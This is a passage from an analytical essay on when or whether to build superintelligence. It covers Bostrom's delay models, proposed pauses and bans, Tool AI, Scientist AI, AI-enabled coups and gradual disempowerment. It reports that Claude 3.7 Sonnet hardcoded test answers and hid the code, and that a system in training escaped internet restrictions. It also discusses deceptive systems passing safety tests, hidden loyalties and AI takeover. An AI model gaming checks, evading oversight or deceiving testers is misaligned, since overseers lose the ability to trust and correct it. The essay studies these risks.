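| 3% discount rate, and life after launch is twice as good | none | 6.7 years |
| The same, with moderate risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

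Discounting favors waiting because it shrinks the value of distant centuries much more than the value of the next few decades. But it favors hurrying if a successful launch makes life much better, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner. At 10% progress, life after the launch has to be only about 23% better than life now for this to happen.

A better future can justify only so much haste. With a 3% discount rate and 10% progress, an immediate launch is never best if the risk is above 34%, even if life afterwards would be ten thousand times better. This is because a more valuable future gives more reason both to reach it sooner and to avoid losing it.

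To allow for diminishing marginal utility, Bostrom makes the value of a life grow with its length raised to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. He remarks that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Someone who valued life this way would refuse that bet, but would accept it if the chance of dying were just under 40%. Hardly anyone would accept those odds either, so the last row of the table probably understates how cautious people are.

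Safety tests let people choose a rule for responding to the results instead of fixing a launch date in advance. In Bostrom's model, nobody knows at first whether launch risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. In one scenario the tests lengthen the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lower the average launch risk from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, and the risk rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. People are better off in both cases, because they launch early when systems keep passing and hold back when systems keep failing. But the model doesn't allow for a deceptive system that could recognize the tests and pass them however dangerous it was.

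Many people also think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favors an earlier launch because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain, and the old and sick are also the least able to wait for better odds. In poor countries, shorter life expectancy outweighs the extra time people would otherwise have from being younger on average.

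A prioritarian could reach the opposite conclusion by holding that about 70 years make a full life and that further years add little. The young would then have the strongest claim, since a failed launch could deprive them of a normal lifespan, and the best delay would be much longer. Bostrom replies that people hold this view because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which the new medicine is supposed to cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, which found that most valued their remaining time highly even in poor health. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

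### Hurrying first and pausing late

Safety progress is unlikely to be steady, so Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. During the first, nobody has a system capable enough to launch, so researchers have to study weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. The second begins once such a system exists and researchers can test it under controlled conditions, and even use it to help with the safety work.

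For this second phase, Bostrom assumes that launch risk falls by 70% a year for almost four months, then 25% a year for one year, then 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The risk falls by nearly half in the first 16 months. At the 5% rate, it then falls by less than a quarter over the next five years.

The best time to launch is therefore often when progress slows. With the same discounting, better life and risk aversion as in the last row of the table above, if the risk is 50% when the second phase begins, the best pause is 1.3 years. The launch would still carry a risk of about 26%. In most of his scenarios the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years, but if the initial risk is very low, there should be no pause.

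Time in the first phase, before a capable system exists, is worth much less. Suppose that such a system is 20 years away and that a launch risk of 50% falls by 5% a year until then. On Bostrom's numbers, people would do best to skip those 20 years if they could, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26%. Waiting the 20 years and then pausing for 11 months would lower the risk to about 10%, but many of them would die before they could benefit. Bostrom's summary, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means reaching a capable system quickly and then taking time before launching it.

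Amodei's view that a slowdown is worth more now than in 2023 rests on similar reasoning. But Bostrom chose the rates in his schedule to illustrate the idea, and nobody has measured them. If the burst of progress at the end is smaller than he assumes, the case for rushing towards it is weaker.

The schedule also depends on a system being harmless until people launch it. OpenAI's incident of 20 September, in which a system still in training got past the restrictions on its internet access, suggests that a system can be dangerous before then. Bostrom does consider a world that becomes more dangerous once such systems exist. If everyone's death rate doubles at that point, the best pause for a 20% risk shrinks from 1.3 years to under seven months. But if the danger comes from the unlaunched system itself, building it sooner brings that danger sooner, and the researchers no longer get their burst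 of safety progress without added danger.

### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom wants the option of a short, late pause, but he is wary of campaigns for one. He lists 14 ways a pause, or trying to bring one about, could do harm.

If a pause in AI development comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause when it would help. If people ignore campaigners' predictions of disaster and no disaster follows, they may ignore the next warning too. A pause could also continue after it has served its purpose. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water, because they may postpone the launch each time the date arrives.

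A pause has other dangers. Work may move to less careful companies or less cooperative countries. If the rules exempt national security, it may move to the military, with more emphasis on destructive uses and less public oversight. Chips and algorithms may keep improving while nobody trains large systems, so developers could make a sudden leap when the pause ends. That may be riskier than steady progress because society would have had no practice with the stages in between. A body strong enough to enforce a pause everywhere might also become a tyranny.

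How serious these problems are depends on who does the pausing. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading developer using some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was a small delay of this kind. But leads at the frontier last only a few months, so the delay can't be much longer unless competitors agree to stop too. A government moratorium could last longer, but it brings more risk of bad rules and military exemptions. A worldwide ban with strict inspection would avoid some of those exemptions, but with a greater risk that it never ends. Bostrom sees some promise in a limited deal in which the United States and China both suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centers are idle.

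Bostrom attaches no probabilities to these items, and some make others less likely. For example, a pause that developers can easily evade is unlikely to prevent superintelligence forever. One commenter pointed out that the warning about pausing too early may have been fair in 2023 but is much less convincing in 2026. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy.

### Whose consent counts

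A surgeon needs the patient's permission to operate, and the mathematician Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom writes nothing about consent, an omission he calls shockingly elitist. He thinks the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable condition for the most momentous action in human history. He doesn't demand unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. He had already argued for informed consent in a 2025 paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*.

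A commenter objected that the surgery comparison gives the patient no say. Bostrom replied that an analysis can help a patient decide without deciding for them, and that people can likewise work out how a launch would affect various interests, regardless of who should make the choice. He also expects the real decision to come from a process that is neither ideal nor fully legitimate, and he wants people to know which way to nudge it.

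This is a fair defense of doing the calculation, but the comparison with a heart patient is still flawed, because he risks only his own life. Humanity would be more like a hospital ward where everybody has to have the same operation on the same date. At 10% safety progress, Bostrom's formula implies that a person with ten years left should accept a launch risk of about 48%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, however, already has the death rate that superintelligence is supposed to provide. In terms of survival, she loses almost nothing by waiting for years, so she should accept hardly any risk. Half the world's population is younger than about 31, so a vote of the kind Haggstrom wants might well favor delay.

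Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under attack. In Haggstrom's account, readers come away thinking that superintelligence should come soon, but anyone who objects is told that the paper only explores one moral view. Bostrom told his critics that he doesn't regard the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and that working out one view at a time is normal in philosophy. His earlier papers worked out the impersonal view.

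That is true, and he states the restriction plainly near the start. But he also writes, without that restriction, that surgery is the appropriate comparison. The comparison doesn't fit the impersonal view, because humanity as a whole is not dying.

Haggstrom's worst fear was that Amodei would read the paper and press ahead even faster. Later in 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down.

### What people want besides more years

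The models count quality-adjusted years of life. People also want their children to be happy, and many want humanity to continue after they die. Haggstrom suggests asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects most would find the question absurd and refuse even a 1% chance. He has no survey to support this, but the burden of proof is surely on those who think the answer would be 19%.

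Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out. A grandmother may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may prefer an earlier one for hers. He says concern for humanity's survival belongs to the analysis he set aside.

One participant in the online debate thought that gap was fatal. He argued that under a policy indifferent to extinction as long as living people benefit, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality. Another replied that people do not act as if they care much about the distant future. Birth rates are falling around the world, and in a survey by the psychologist Stefan Schubert and colleagues, people asked in the most direct way did not find human extinction uniquely bad. The first participant pointed to policies for storing nuclear waste safely for hundreds of years. Bostrom answered that governments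 spend far less on such policies than on the comfort of present citizens, and leave their successors large debts.

Even a modest concern for future generations is enough to change Bostrom's result, though he is probably right about how governments behave. One commenter tried a variation in which people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live later. In the basic model, with the risk falling by 10% a year, they could then wait about 11 years instead of eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and nearly 20 years instead of 9.4 if it starts at 50%. In both cases, the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%. Life expectancy changes slowly around the launch date that maximizes it, so people can make their descendants much safer while giving up fairly little of their own life expectancy.

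### If superintelligence does not end ageing

Some commenters called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary, since a million could just as well have been used and would have made haste look even better. The choice hardly affects the timing model, where using a million years raises the acceptable risk at 10% progress only from 18.6% to 19.2%.

If a successful launch raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the acceptable risk would fall to about 6%. The best delay would then be 11 years for a starting risk of 20%, and between 19 and 20 years for a starting risk of 50%.

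However, doubt about whether superintelligence would end ageing is not enough to produce such delays. If it has only a 10% chance of ending ageing and otherwise adds just 20 years of life, average life after a successful launch is 194 years, and the acceptable risk is still 15%. Most of that average comes from the small chance of an enormous lifespan, much as Bostrom's 2003 argument depends on small chances of an enormous future. Anyone who rejects that kind of reasoning about future generations should be equally suspicious of it here.

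Medicine might also make great progress without superintelligence. Bostrom calculates that if people were confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for a much safer launch would expose them to less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. In his two-phase model, if the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 as soon as a capable system exists, before anyone launches it, and the risk at that point is 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 1.5% extends that pause to almost 15 years.

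Bostrom thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away, and that clinical trials and the slow spread of new treatments would delay it. But he allows that it could come from specialized AI or from systems short of superintelligence. Critics complained that he worked out the effects of such a breakthrough without estimating how likely it is, although a good chance of one would remove much of the reason to hurry.

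## The view that limited systems can deliver the benefits without superintelligence

Many opponents of superintelligence think more limited AI could deliver medical breakthroughs and most of the other benefits people hope for. If so, people do not have to choose between speed and safety. Suppose limited systems soon halved the yearly chance of death in Bostrom's basic model, from 2.5% to 1.25%. By his formula, with safety progress of 10% a year, the best delay would grow from eight months to about six and a half years if launch risk starts at 20%, and from 9.4 years to about 15 if it starts at 50%. The risk worth accepting at launch would fall from 19% to 10%.

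Whether limited systems can deliver "most" of the benefits depends on what people want. In Bostrom's model, nearly all the value of a successful launch comes from lives of 1,400 years, which few people expect from limited systems. Someone who hopes for cures for cancer and dementia needs superintelligence much less than someone who hopes to end ageing.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares do not count the benefits

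Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares is its president. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky recalls that he once hoped to create AI as quickly as possible, and writes that he and Soares would think it a great tragedy if humanity never built smarter-than-human minds. They don't count the benefits as a reason to build such minds now because they expect that nobody would live to receive them.

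In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares start their argument from how developers make AI systems. Developers adjust billions or trillions of numbers until the outputs score well, rather than writing a system's behavior line by line, and nobody can reliably read a goal in those numbers or write one into them. When developers train systems on longer and harder tasks, they reward whatever gets the task done, including persistence and initiative. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the book's website, gives an early example. Although nobody had asked it to cheat, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers without solving the problem, and users reported that it hid the code that did this.

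Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a sufficiently capable system will pursue goals that nobody chose. A superintelligence with such goals would have reason to get rid of people, because they might build a rival, and it would easily win. Researchers could not learn from the failure, because the hardest alignment problems may appear only when a system is too powerful to correct. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), quotes the claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's book that this applies to any superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques".

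There is good evidence that training produces behavior nobody intended, and the incidents of 2026 have added to it. The argument that such behavior would lead to extinction is weaker. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by a reader who had hoped for a clear explanation of why experts worry, calls the book vague and its argument "completely abstract". A system can learn to cheat on tests without having a lasting plan that conflicts with human survival.

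Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Bostrom partly about the odds. At a launch risk of 98%, just above the threshold in his simplest model, a launch would give people 28 more years on average, compared with 40 without it, so even someone who cared only about people now alive should refuse. At 50% the model favors launching, so they need their other argument, that "now or never" is a false choice. They want medical research to continue with help from narrow AI (systems built for one kind of task). For people who will die before the cures arrive, they recommend brain preservation, in the hope that future doctors can revive them. They think this offers better odds than a rogue superintelligence would, but the odds could still be poor, since nobody has yet revived a preserved human brain.

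### The 2025 call for a prohibition

On 22 October 2025, a much broader group made a similar request (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. By the summer of 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures.

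Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the best-known signatories, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, and five Nobel laureates. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who agree on little else in American politics, both signed. Several signatories said that superintelligence was unnecessary as well as dangerous. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, for example, wants rapid development of AI tools that help cure diseases, but no autonomous machines smarter than people.

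In a poll of Americans that the institute released with the statement, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, used the second figure to claim that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because the 95% includes anyone who wants rapid progress with a few modest rules.

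The institute also defines superintelligence in two ways. On the statement's page, it means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while in the press release it means AI that can outperform all humans at "most" of them. The difference mattered little in 2025 but matters more for systems as uneven as GPT-6.2, because such a system could pass the weaker test years before the stronger one.

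### Keeping three properties apart

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute and now its executive director, had already described what people could build instead in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). He traces the worst dangers to the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, is highly capable, but only at that game. A passive question-answering system may be both general and capable, but it isn't autonomous because it acts only when asked. Aguirre calls systems that lack at least one of the three properties "Tool AI", though he warns that those with two of them need a great deal of care.

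He would keep developers away from the full combination in four ways:

1. Companies report the computation that they use to train and run large models. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation.
2. Governments cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP, more than any system had used by early 2025, and cap the speed at which a system runs at 10²⁰ FLOP a second. By Aguirre's rough conversion, that speed takes about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.
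3. Developers of systems that combine all three properties face strict liability, which means that they pay for any harm whether or not anyone can prove they were careless. A developer escapes this by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.
4. Regulators license systems in tiers. For the most capable, developers must provide numerical guarantees of safety and controllability before they start building.

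The caps are meant to rule out superintelligence, while liability and licensing discourage the less extreme systems that the caps would let through.

Aguirre would also combine limited components into larger systems whose workings people can follow. He cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed in 2019 that very advanced AI could consist of many separate services, each doing a bounded task, rather than a single agent with its own goals.

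Aguirre accepts that cures for all diseases would take longer with limited systems, which he calls "a real cost". He argues that waiting is much better than rushing, because almost everyone will get the rewards in the end. On the person-affecting view, this argument holds only if the wait is short or the limited systems keep people alive in the meantime.

### An AI that explains but does not act

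*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" designed to have no autonomy. It combines a world model, which produces theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which answers questions by weighing those theories according to how probable they are.

Suppose a researcher asks whether a new drug will damage the liver. One theory, with a probability of 70%, implies a 2% chance of damage, and another, with a probability of 30%, implies a 40% chance. Weighting each prediction by the probability of its theory gives 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 40%, or 13.4%. A system that relied only on the most probable theory would give 2%, and the researcher might go ahead with a dangerous trial. The system can also help choose experiments by estimating how much each possible result would narrow down the theories.

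To keep the system from acquiring goals, Bengio and colleagues define a good answer without reference to its effects on the world, so the system gains nothing by influencing events. But a forecast can change the outcome it predicts even if the forecaster doesn't intend it to, as when a confident election forecast persuades one side's voters to stay home. The researchers therefore let users ask what would happen if the system did not exist or had no effect.

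Scientist AI has three proposed uses. The first is ordinary science, including medicine. The second is as a guardrail for AI agents. When an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the chance of harm, and software blocks the action if that chance is too high. Setting the limit is difficult because small risks add up over many actions. If agents take a million actions a day and each carries a risk just under one in a million, there will be almost one harmful event a day on average.

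The third use is to help researchers build superintelligence more safely, so for Bengio the limited system may be a step toward superintelligence. AI companies also plan to use each generation of AI to align the next. Aguirre compares the companies' plan to a fern that persuades a first-grader to look after it. The first-grader leaves instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors, who will care about the fern only if he happens to like ferns. Bengio's version avoids part of this problem if his system has no aims of its own to pass on. The 2025 paper presents this lack of aims as a design goal and supports it with theoretical arguments, but researchers would still have to show that the goal is met in a system as capable as the agents it is supposed to check.

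### Whether buyers would settle for tools

An assistant that finds a cheap flight is more useful if it also books the flight, moves the conflicting meeting and files the expense claim. If people still have to spend a tenth of the original time approving the work, a tool can make them at most ten times faster, however good it gets. An agent that works unsupervised doesn't have this limit, and a company that uses one can undercut a company that doesn't. The advantage is large in software but smaller where something else limits the speed of the work, as clinical trials do in medicine.

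Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the market won't stop at tools, which is one reason they want a law. Aguirre hopes that strict liability would change what is profitable, since executives who might face personal criminal charges would hesitate to build a fully autonomous system. Liability deters disasters after which courts still function and the company can pay damages. It does much less to deter extinction, and Aguirre concludes that large-scale risks need regulation.

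A harder problem is that a good tool is easy to turn into an agent. A short program can query a passive system for the step most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that step, report the result and repeat. *Against agents as an approach to aligned transformative AI* argues that transformative AI doesn't strictly need agents and that humans should "ultimately supply the volition". In this loop a person supplies the goal, but nobody reviews the steps. *LLMs as a planning overhang* adds that passive planners and forecasters could make later agents more dangerous, because an agent that plans poorly could use them.

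Aguirre concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training systems to have a weakened ability to plan, or to avoid answering questions about what to do. Both restrictions would make the tool less useful, and anyone who obtained a copy could try to undo them. A rule that allows tools and forbids agents therefore has to cover what people connect to a system as well as the system itself.

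### Where to draw the line

A limit on computation is easier to check than a limit on intelligence. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so governments would have to watch relatively few places. But the proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues would prohibit new training above 10²⁴ FLOP, while letting people keep using existing systems.

| Training computation | What falls there |
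|---|---|
| About 10²⁰ FLOP | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |
| 10²² FLOP | Scher and colleagues require approval and monitoring above this |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues prohibit training above this |
| 4 to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models from 2025 |
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | GPT-4, from 2023 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Aguirre's cap |

AlphaFold's place in the table supports the case for limited systems. It is one of the most useful scientific tools AI has produced, and developers could train a hundred models of its size within the amount of computation that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. Scher and colleagues also make exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement mentions medical diagnosis and scientific discovery. But new general-purpose models would have to be trained with less than a tenth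 of the computation used to train GPT-4.

Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system needs, and the amount falls as methods improve. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, what takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in about seven and a half years. Either the cap must keep falling or research into better methods must stop. Scher and colleagues would restrict the research as well, which is much more intrusive than counting chips. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, also on the book's website, argues for acting early because a ban today need not be very invasive, but if progress continues, people might be able to do meaningful AI development on a laptop in ten years.

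Tegmark has another answer to the problem of defining superintelligence. Metaverse Imagen's *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*, an account of his debate with the policy writer Dean Ball, describes a licensing scheme like the one for medicines. Each company would have to show that its system won't escape human control or help terrorists make bioweapons, so regulators would not need to define superintelligence. But somebody must still decide what counts as proof. There may be no adequate test yet for a system that can recognize and deceive its testers, and if so, the standard amounts to a ban.

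Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* also raises Bostrom's concern that research would move to less regulated countries. Supporters of a treaty largely accept this. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want a worldwide agreement led by both countries.

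### Whether a ban would ever end

Bostrom fears that a pause could outlast its purpose. Russell responds to such worries by saying that the 2025 statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. But the statement doesn't specify which body would decide whether scientists have reached a consensus, or set a date for that decision.

Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last "potentially decades". They would consider lifting it once alignment researchers have a record of success over several years, there is broad agreement that their methods work, and strong controls on misuse are in place. MIRI's summary adds a review conference every three years and a right to withdraw on 12 months' notice. But fundamental changes need the agreement of both the United States and China, so either could keep the ban in place. During the notice period,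 the other members may take steps to ensure that the departing state can't build superintelligence.

The case for the ban could also justify never lifting it. If the hardest alignment problems appear only in systems too powerful to correct, years of success with weaker systems can't show that researchers have solved them. Anyone who finds this argument convincing in 2026 could find it just as convincing in 2056. The alternative is a ban with a fixed term. *Local detours on a narrow path* examines one such plan, *A Narrow Path*, which starts with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. A fixed term keeps the ban from becoming permanent by default, but it might expire before anyone knows how to build superintelligence safely.

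In a 2026 conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would give up beneficial capabilities and America's lead, impose costs on industry and open some paths to authoritarian rule, but they think racing would be worse.

### Doubts about the danger itself

These restrictions would be wasted if superintelligence were not a real danger. A critic in Persuasion, replying to a call for a treaty, thinks the fear rests on three mistakes. The critic regards intelligence as a subjective judgment, like beauty, and so thinks it makes no sense to speak of machines exceeding humans. The critic also expects self-improvement to level off, as nearly every process does, and argues that machines do not spontaneously develop goals of their own.

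The first two points do little to remove the danger. A system that is good enough at hacking, planning and persuasion can be dangerous without a high score on a single scale of intelligence. Improvement may well level off, but the speed of passenger aircraft leveled off far above that of any bird, and the critic gives no reason to think AI will level off near the human level.

The point about goals is more serious, and others share it. *Computers Don't Want* (Computational Complexity, 2025) says that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could undoubtedly do it, but questions whether to reason about AI as though it had preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not require AI to have feelings or desires. A chess program has neither, but people can predict its moves well by expecting it to protect its king. The attack on Hugging Face showed goal-directed behavior of this kind, though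 not the stable, long-term aims that the extinction argument requires.

The critic's argument is stronger on what a ban might prevent. The same AI that could help design a deadly virus could help design a vaccine against it, and might also help with asteroids or failing power grids. Exceptions for narrow systems would preserve some of these benefits, but in an emergency a general system might also coordinate factories and train new workers, as in the scenario *The costs of caution* describes. Narrow systems can also be dangerous. Aguirre would probably put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it only answered questions.

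## The view that control alone does not make the outcome good

An expert virology system that only answers questions is as dangerous as the people who use it, and the same is true of more general systems. People who stress this think that achieving both alignment and controllability would still leave open much of what makes a future good or bad. They rarely think that either is easy to achieve.

### What else has to go right

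Bostrom and colleagues listed these further conditions. They wanted the list to be useful to people who disagree about politics, so they asked how superintelligence should change the priorities people already have, rather than starting from a theory of justice. For example, someone who cares little about foreign aid today might care more once a rich country could end world poverty with a thousandth of its output.

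Their conditions fall under four headings. Efficiency concerns how much there is to share, allocation concerns who gets it, population concerns which new beings people create, and process concerns how people make the decisions. The table gives an example of how each of the eleven conditions other than technical safety could fail. Several of the examples are the researchers' own.

| Heading | Condition | How it could fail |
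|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Quick progress towards safe and useful products | A cure for dementia exists for 15 years before most patients can get it |
| Efficiency | Drastic action if nothing else would prevent a catastrophe | Someone finds a cheap recipe for a doomsday weapon, and no authority can stop it from spreading |
| Efficiency | Order during rapid change | Lawmakers rush through rules for systems that are obsolete before the rules take effect |
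| Allocation | Some benefit for everyone exposed to the risk | A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI bears her share of the danger and gets nothing in return |
| Allocation | At least a little generosity | A state that could end world poverty with 0.1% of its output gives nothing |
| Allocation | Continuity of wealth and power | One company's success wipes out most people's savings within a year |
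| Population | No mistreatment of sentient AI | Developers create and delete millions of suffering systems during training |
| Population | Coordinated choices about creating new beings | A party copies an AI voter ten million times before an election |
| Process | Wisdom and technical understanding | A president chooses between two experts without following either one's argument |
| Process | Fast and decisive government | Countries take ten years to ratify a treaty on systems that change every few months |
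| Process | Willingness to revise old rules | Courts uphold a contract that a superhumanly persuasive AI talked someone into signing |

Obedient AI would make some of these conditions easier to meet, but several of them conflict. Bostrom and colleagues think that stopping a doomsday weapon might take a single world authority or intensive global surveillance, which brings the same danger of tyranny as enforcing a worldwide pause. Being able to change its constitution in a week would help a country respond to an emergency, but would also let it abolish elections that quickly.

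Bostrom and colleagues allow that slowing AI down until ordinary politics can keep up would also meet the condition about speed. This reason for delay does not depend on launch risk. Even if an extra year did not make the machines safer, it could give parliaments and courts time to decide who may command them.

### How a small group could seize power

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Anyone who wants to seize a country normally needs many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse.

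Suppose a coup needs 100 officials to cooperate, and each has a 95% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If AI systems that obey every order, including illegal ones, replace 90 of the officials, the chance rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Real officials watch what others do, and a coup can survive a few refusals, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

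*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes several ways leaders could use AI to avoid needing other people's cooperation. The most open is to make the AI systems that replace soldiers, police and civil servants loyal to one person. A head of state could defend this as ordinary military discipline, and nobody would need to break a law until the human officials who might have objected had been replaced.

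A company's chief executive, or a few engineers with the right access, could also secretly train a system to serve them while it appeared to serve the company's customers. As AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, one hidden loyalty could spread through later generations. An army might then buy the systems because they passed every test, without knowing that they also served someone else.

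A group might need neither kind of loyalty if it alone had access to the best systems. Plotters who rely on people have to find a few talented strategists and hackers they can trust, but the leaders of a top AI company could run vast numbers of copies of a system more capable than any of those people. The danger is greatest when one developer is far ahead, because nobody else has systems good enough to detect or resist the plot.

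An AI system that helps its operator carry out a coup is perfectly aligned with that operator, and a general would see a soldier's refusal to fire on a crowd as a failure of control. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to train systems to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including heads of government and the developers' own executives. They also want outside experts to check systems for secret loyalties, and they want computer security strong enough to stop insiders from tampering with training. They would have developers share powerful capabilities with several parts of government and with the bodies that oversee government, so that no one group has exclusive access.

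Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's would help them detect hidden loyalties in an AI system, although he proposed it mainly for other reasons. Evaluators who see only the finished system could easily miss a hidden loyalty, and they would have a better chance of finding it if they could also inspect the training data and see who changed it.

Training systems to refuse illegitimate orders is harder to get right. After a disputed election, two people may both claim to be president, and the system has to decide which of them to obey. This training also reduces controllability, since there are some orders the system will not follow from anyone. It is safer if the system only declines to take part in a plot, which restores the obstacle that reluctant soldiers used to provide. If it also acted on its own to stop the plot, it would be choosing a country's government.

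One commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that a human coup would also make it easier for misaligned AI to take over. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems to help them seize power, and they could hardly ask other people to help monitor those systems. If so, limits on what any leader can order also protect against rogue AI, and people who disagree about which danger is greater can support the same safeguards.

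### How people could lose influence without a coup

Governments and companies treat people well partly because people can vote them out or shop elsewhere, and partly because states need taxpayers and soldiers and companies need workers and customers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could remove this need for people, even if they can still vote and choose where to shop. This could happen even if every AI system always did exactly what its operator asked.

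The process might start in the economy. A company replaces its analysts with AI because AI costs less, and later replaces its managers because its competitors' automated managers decide faster. The directors approve every step, so no single step looks like a loss of human control. As wages shrink, the state gets more of its tax revenue from AI companies and less from workers, so it has more reason to please the companies. By then AI systems also produce much of what people read and watch, so people might struggle to resist through culture. Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse.

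States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. A ruler who can pay for an army by selling oil needs the public's consent less, and many such states give their citizens little say in government. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did the policing, every state might come to resemble them. This outcome is not inevitable, since Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil and has remained one since. Its example suggests that institutions built before a windfall can survive it, which is a reason to build them early.

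Pensioners are another difficulty for the argument, because they do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend a large share of their budgets on them. They vote in large numbers, and everyone else expects to grow old. People can therefore keep political influence after employers stop needing them. It is less certain that they could keep it if the state no longer needed anybody's work, because today's pensions still depend on the work of other people.

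Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback loops that move society toward disaster, when real societies also resist. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for limits on the use of AI. Jedlička expects larger conflicts between people whose incomes depend on AI and people it has displaced, and notes that the skilled professionals now losing work may be better able to organize than weavers were. He also doubts that the same thing would happen everywhere, since the European Union's protections for workers and the Chinese Communist Party's hold over its economy could each lead AI to develop differently there than in the United States.

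He is right that a gradual loss of influence would probably not be quiet. But a strike works because the employer needs the strikers. The screenwriters could bargain because studios had no good substitute for them, and the machine-breakers, as Jedlička concedes, often had little lasting effect. Resistance therefore has its best chance while AI still needs people's help, and it weakens as the problem gets worse. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people could deal with these problems as they emerge, whereas a coup or an AI takeover might become obvious only when it was too late. People would have more warning of a gradual loss, but they would have to act on it well before it was complete.

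The same post questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned system might handle hard problems much better. It could even increase people's effective control, much as a good lawyer gives a client more control over a dispute. This is persuasive for many decisions, but less so for a government's, because it is unclear whose wishes the system should serve. If the tax office's AI serves the state as an institution, there may be no human with real power over it, and if it serves the president personally, the danger of a coup returns.

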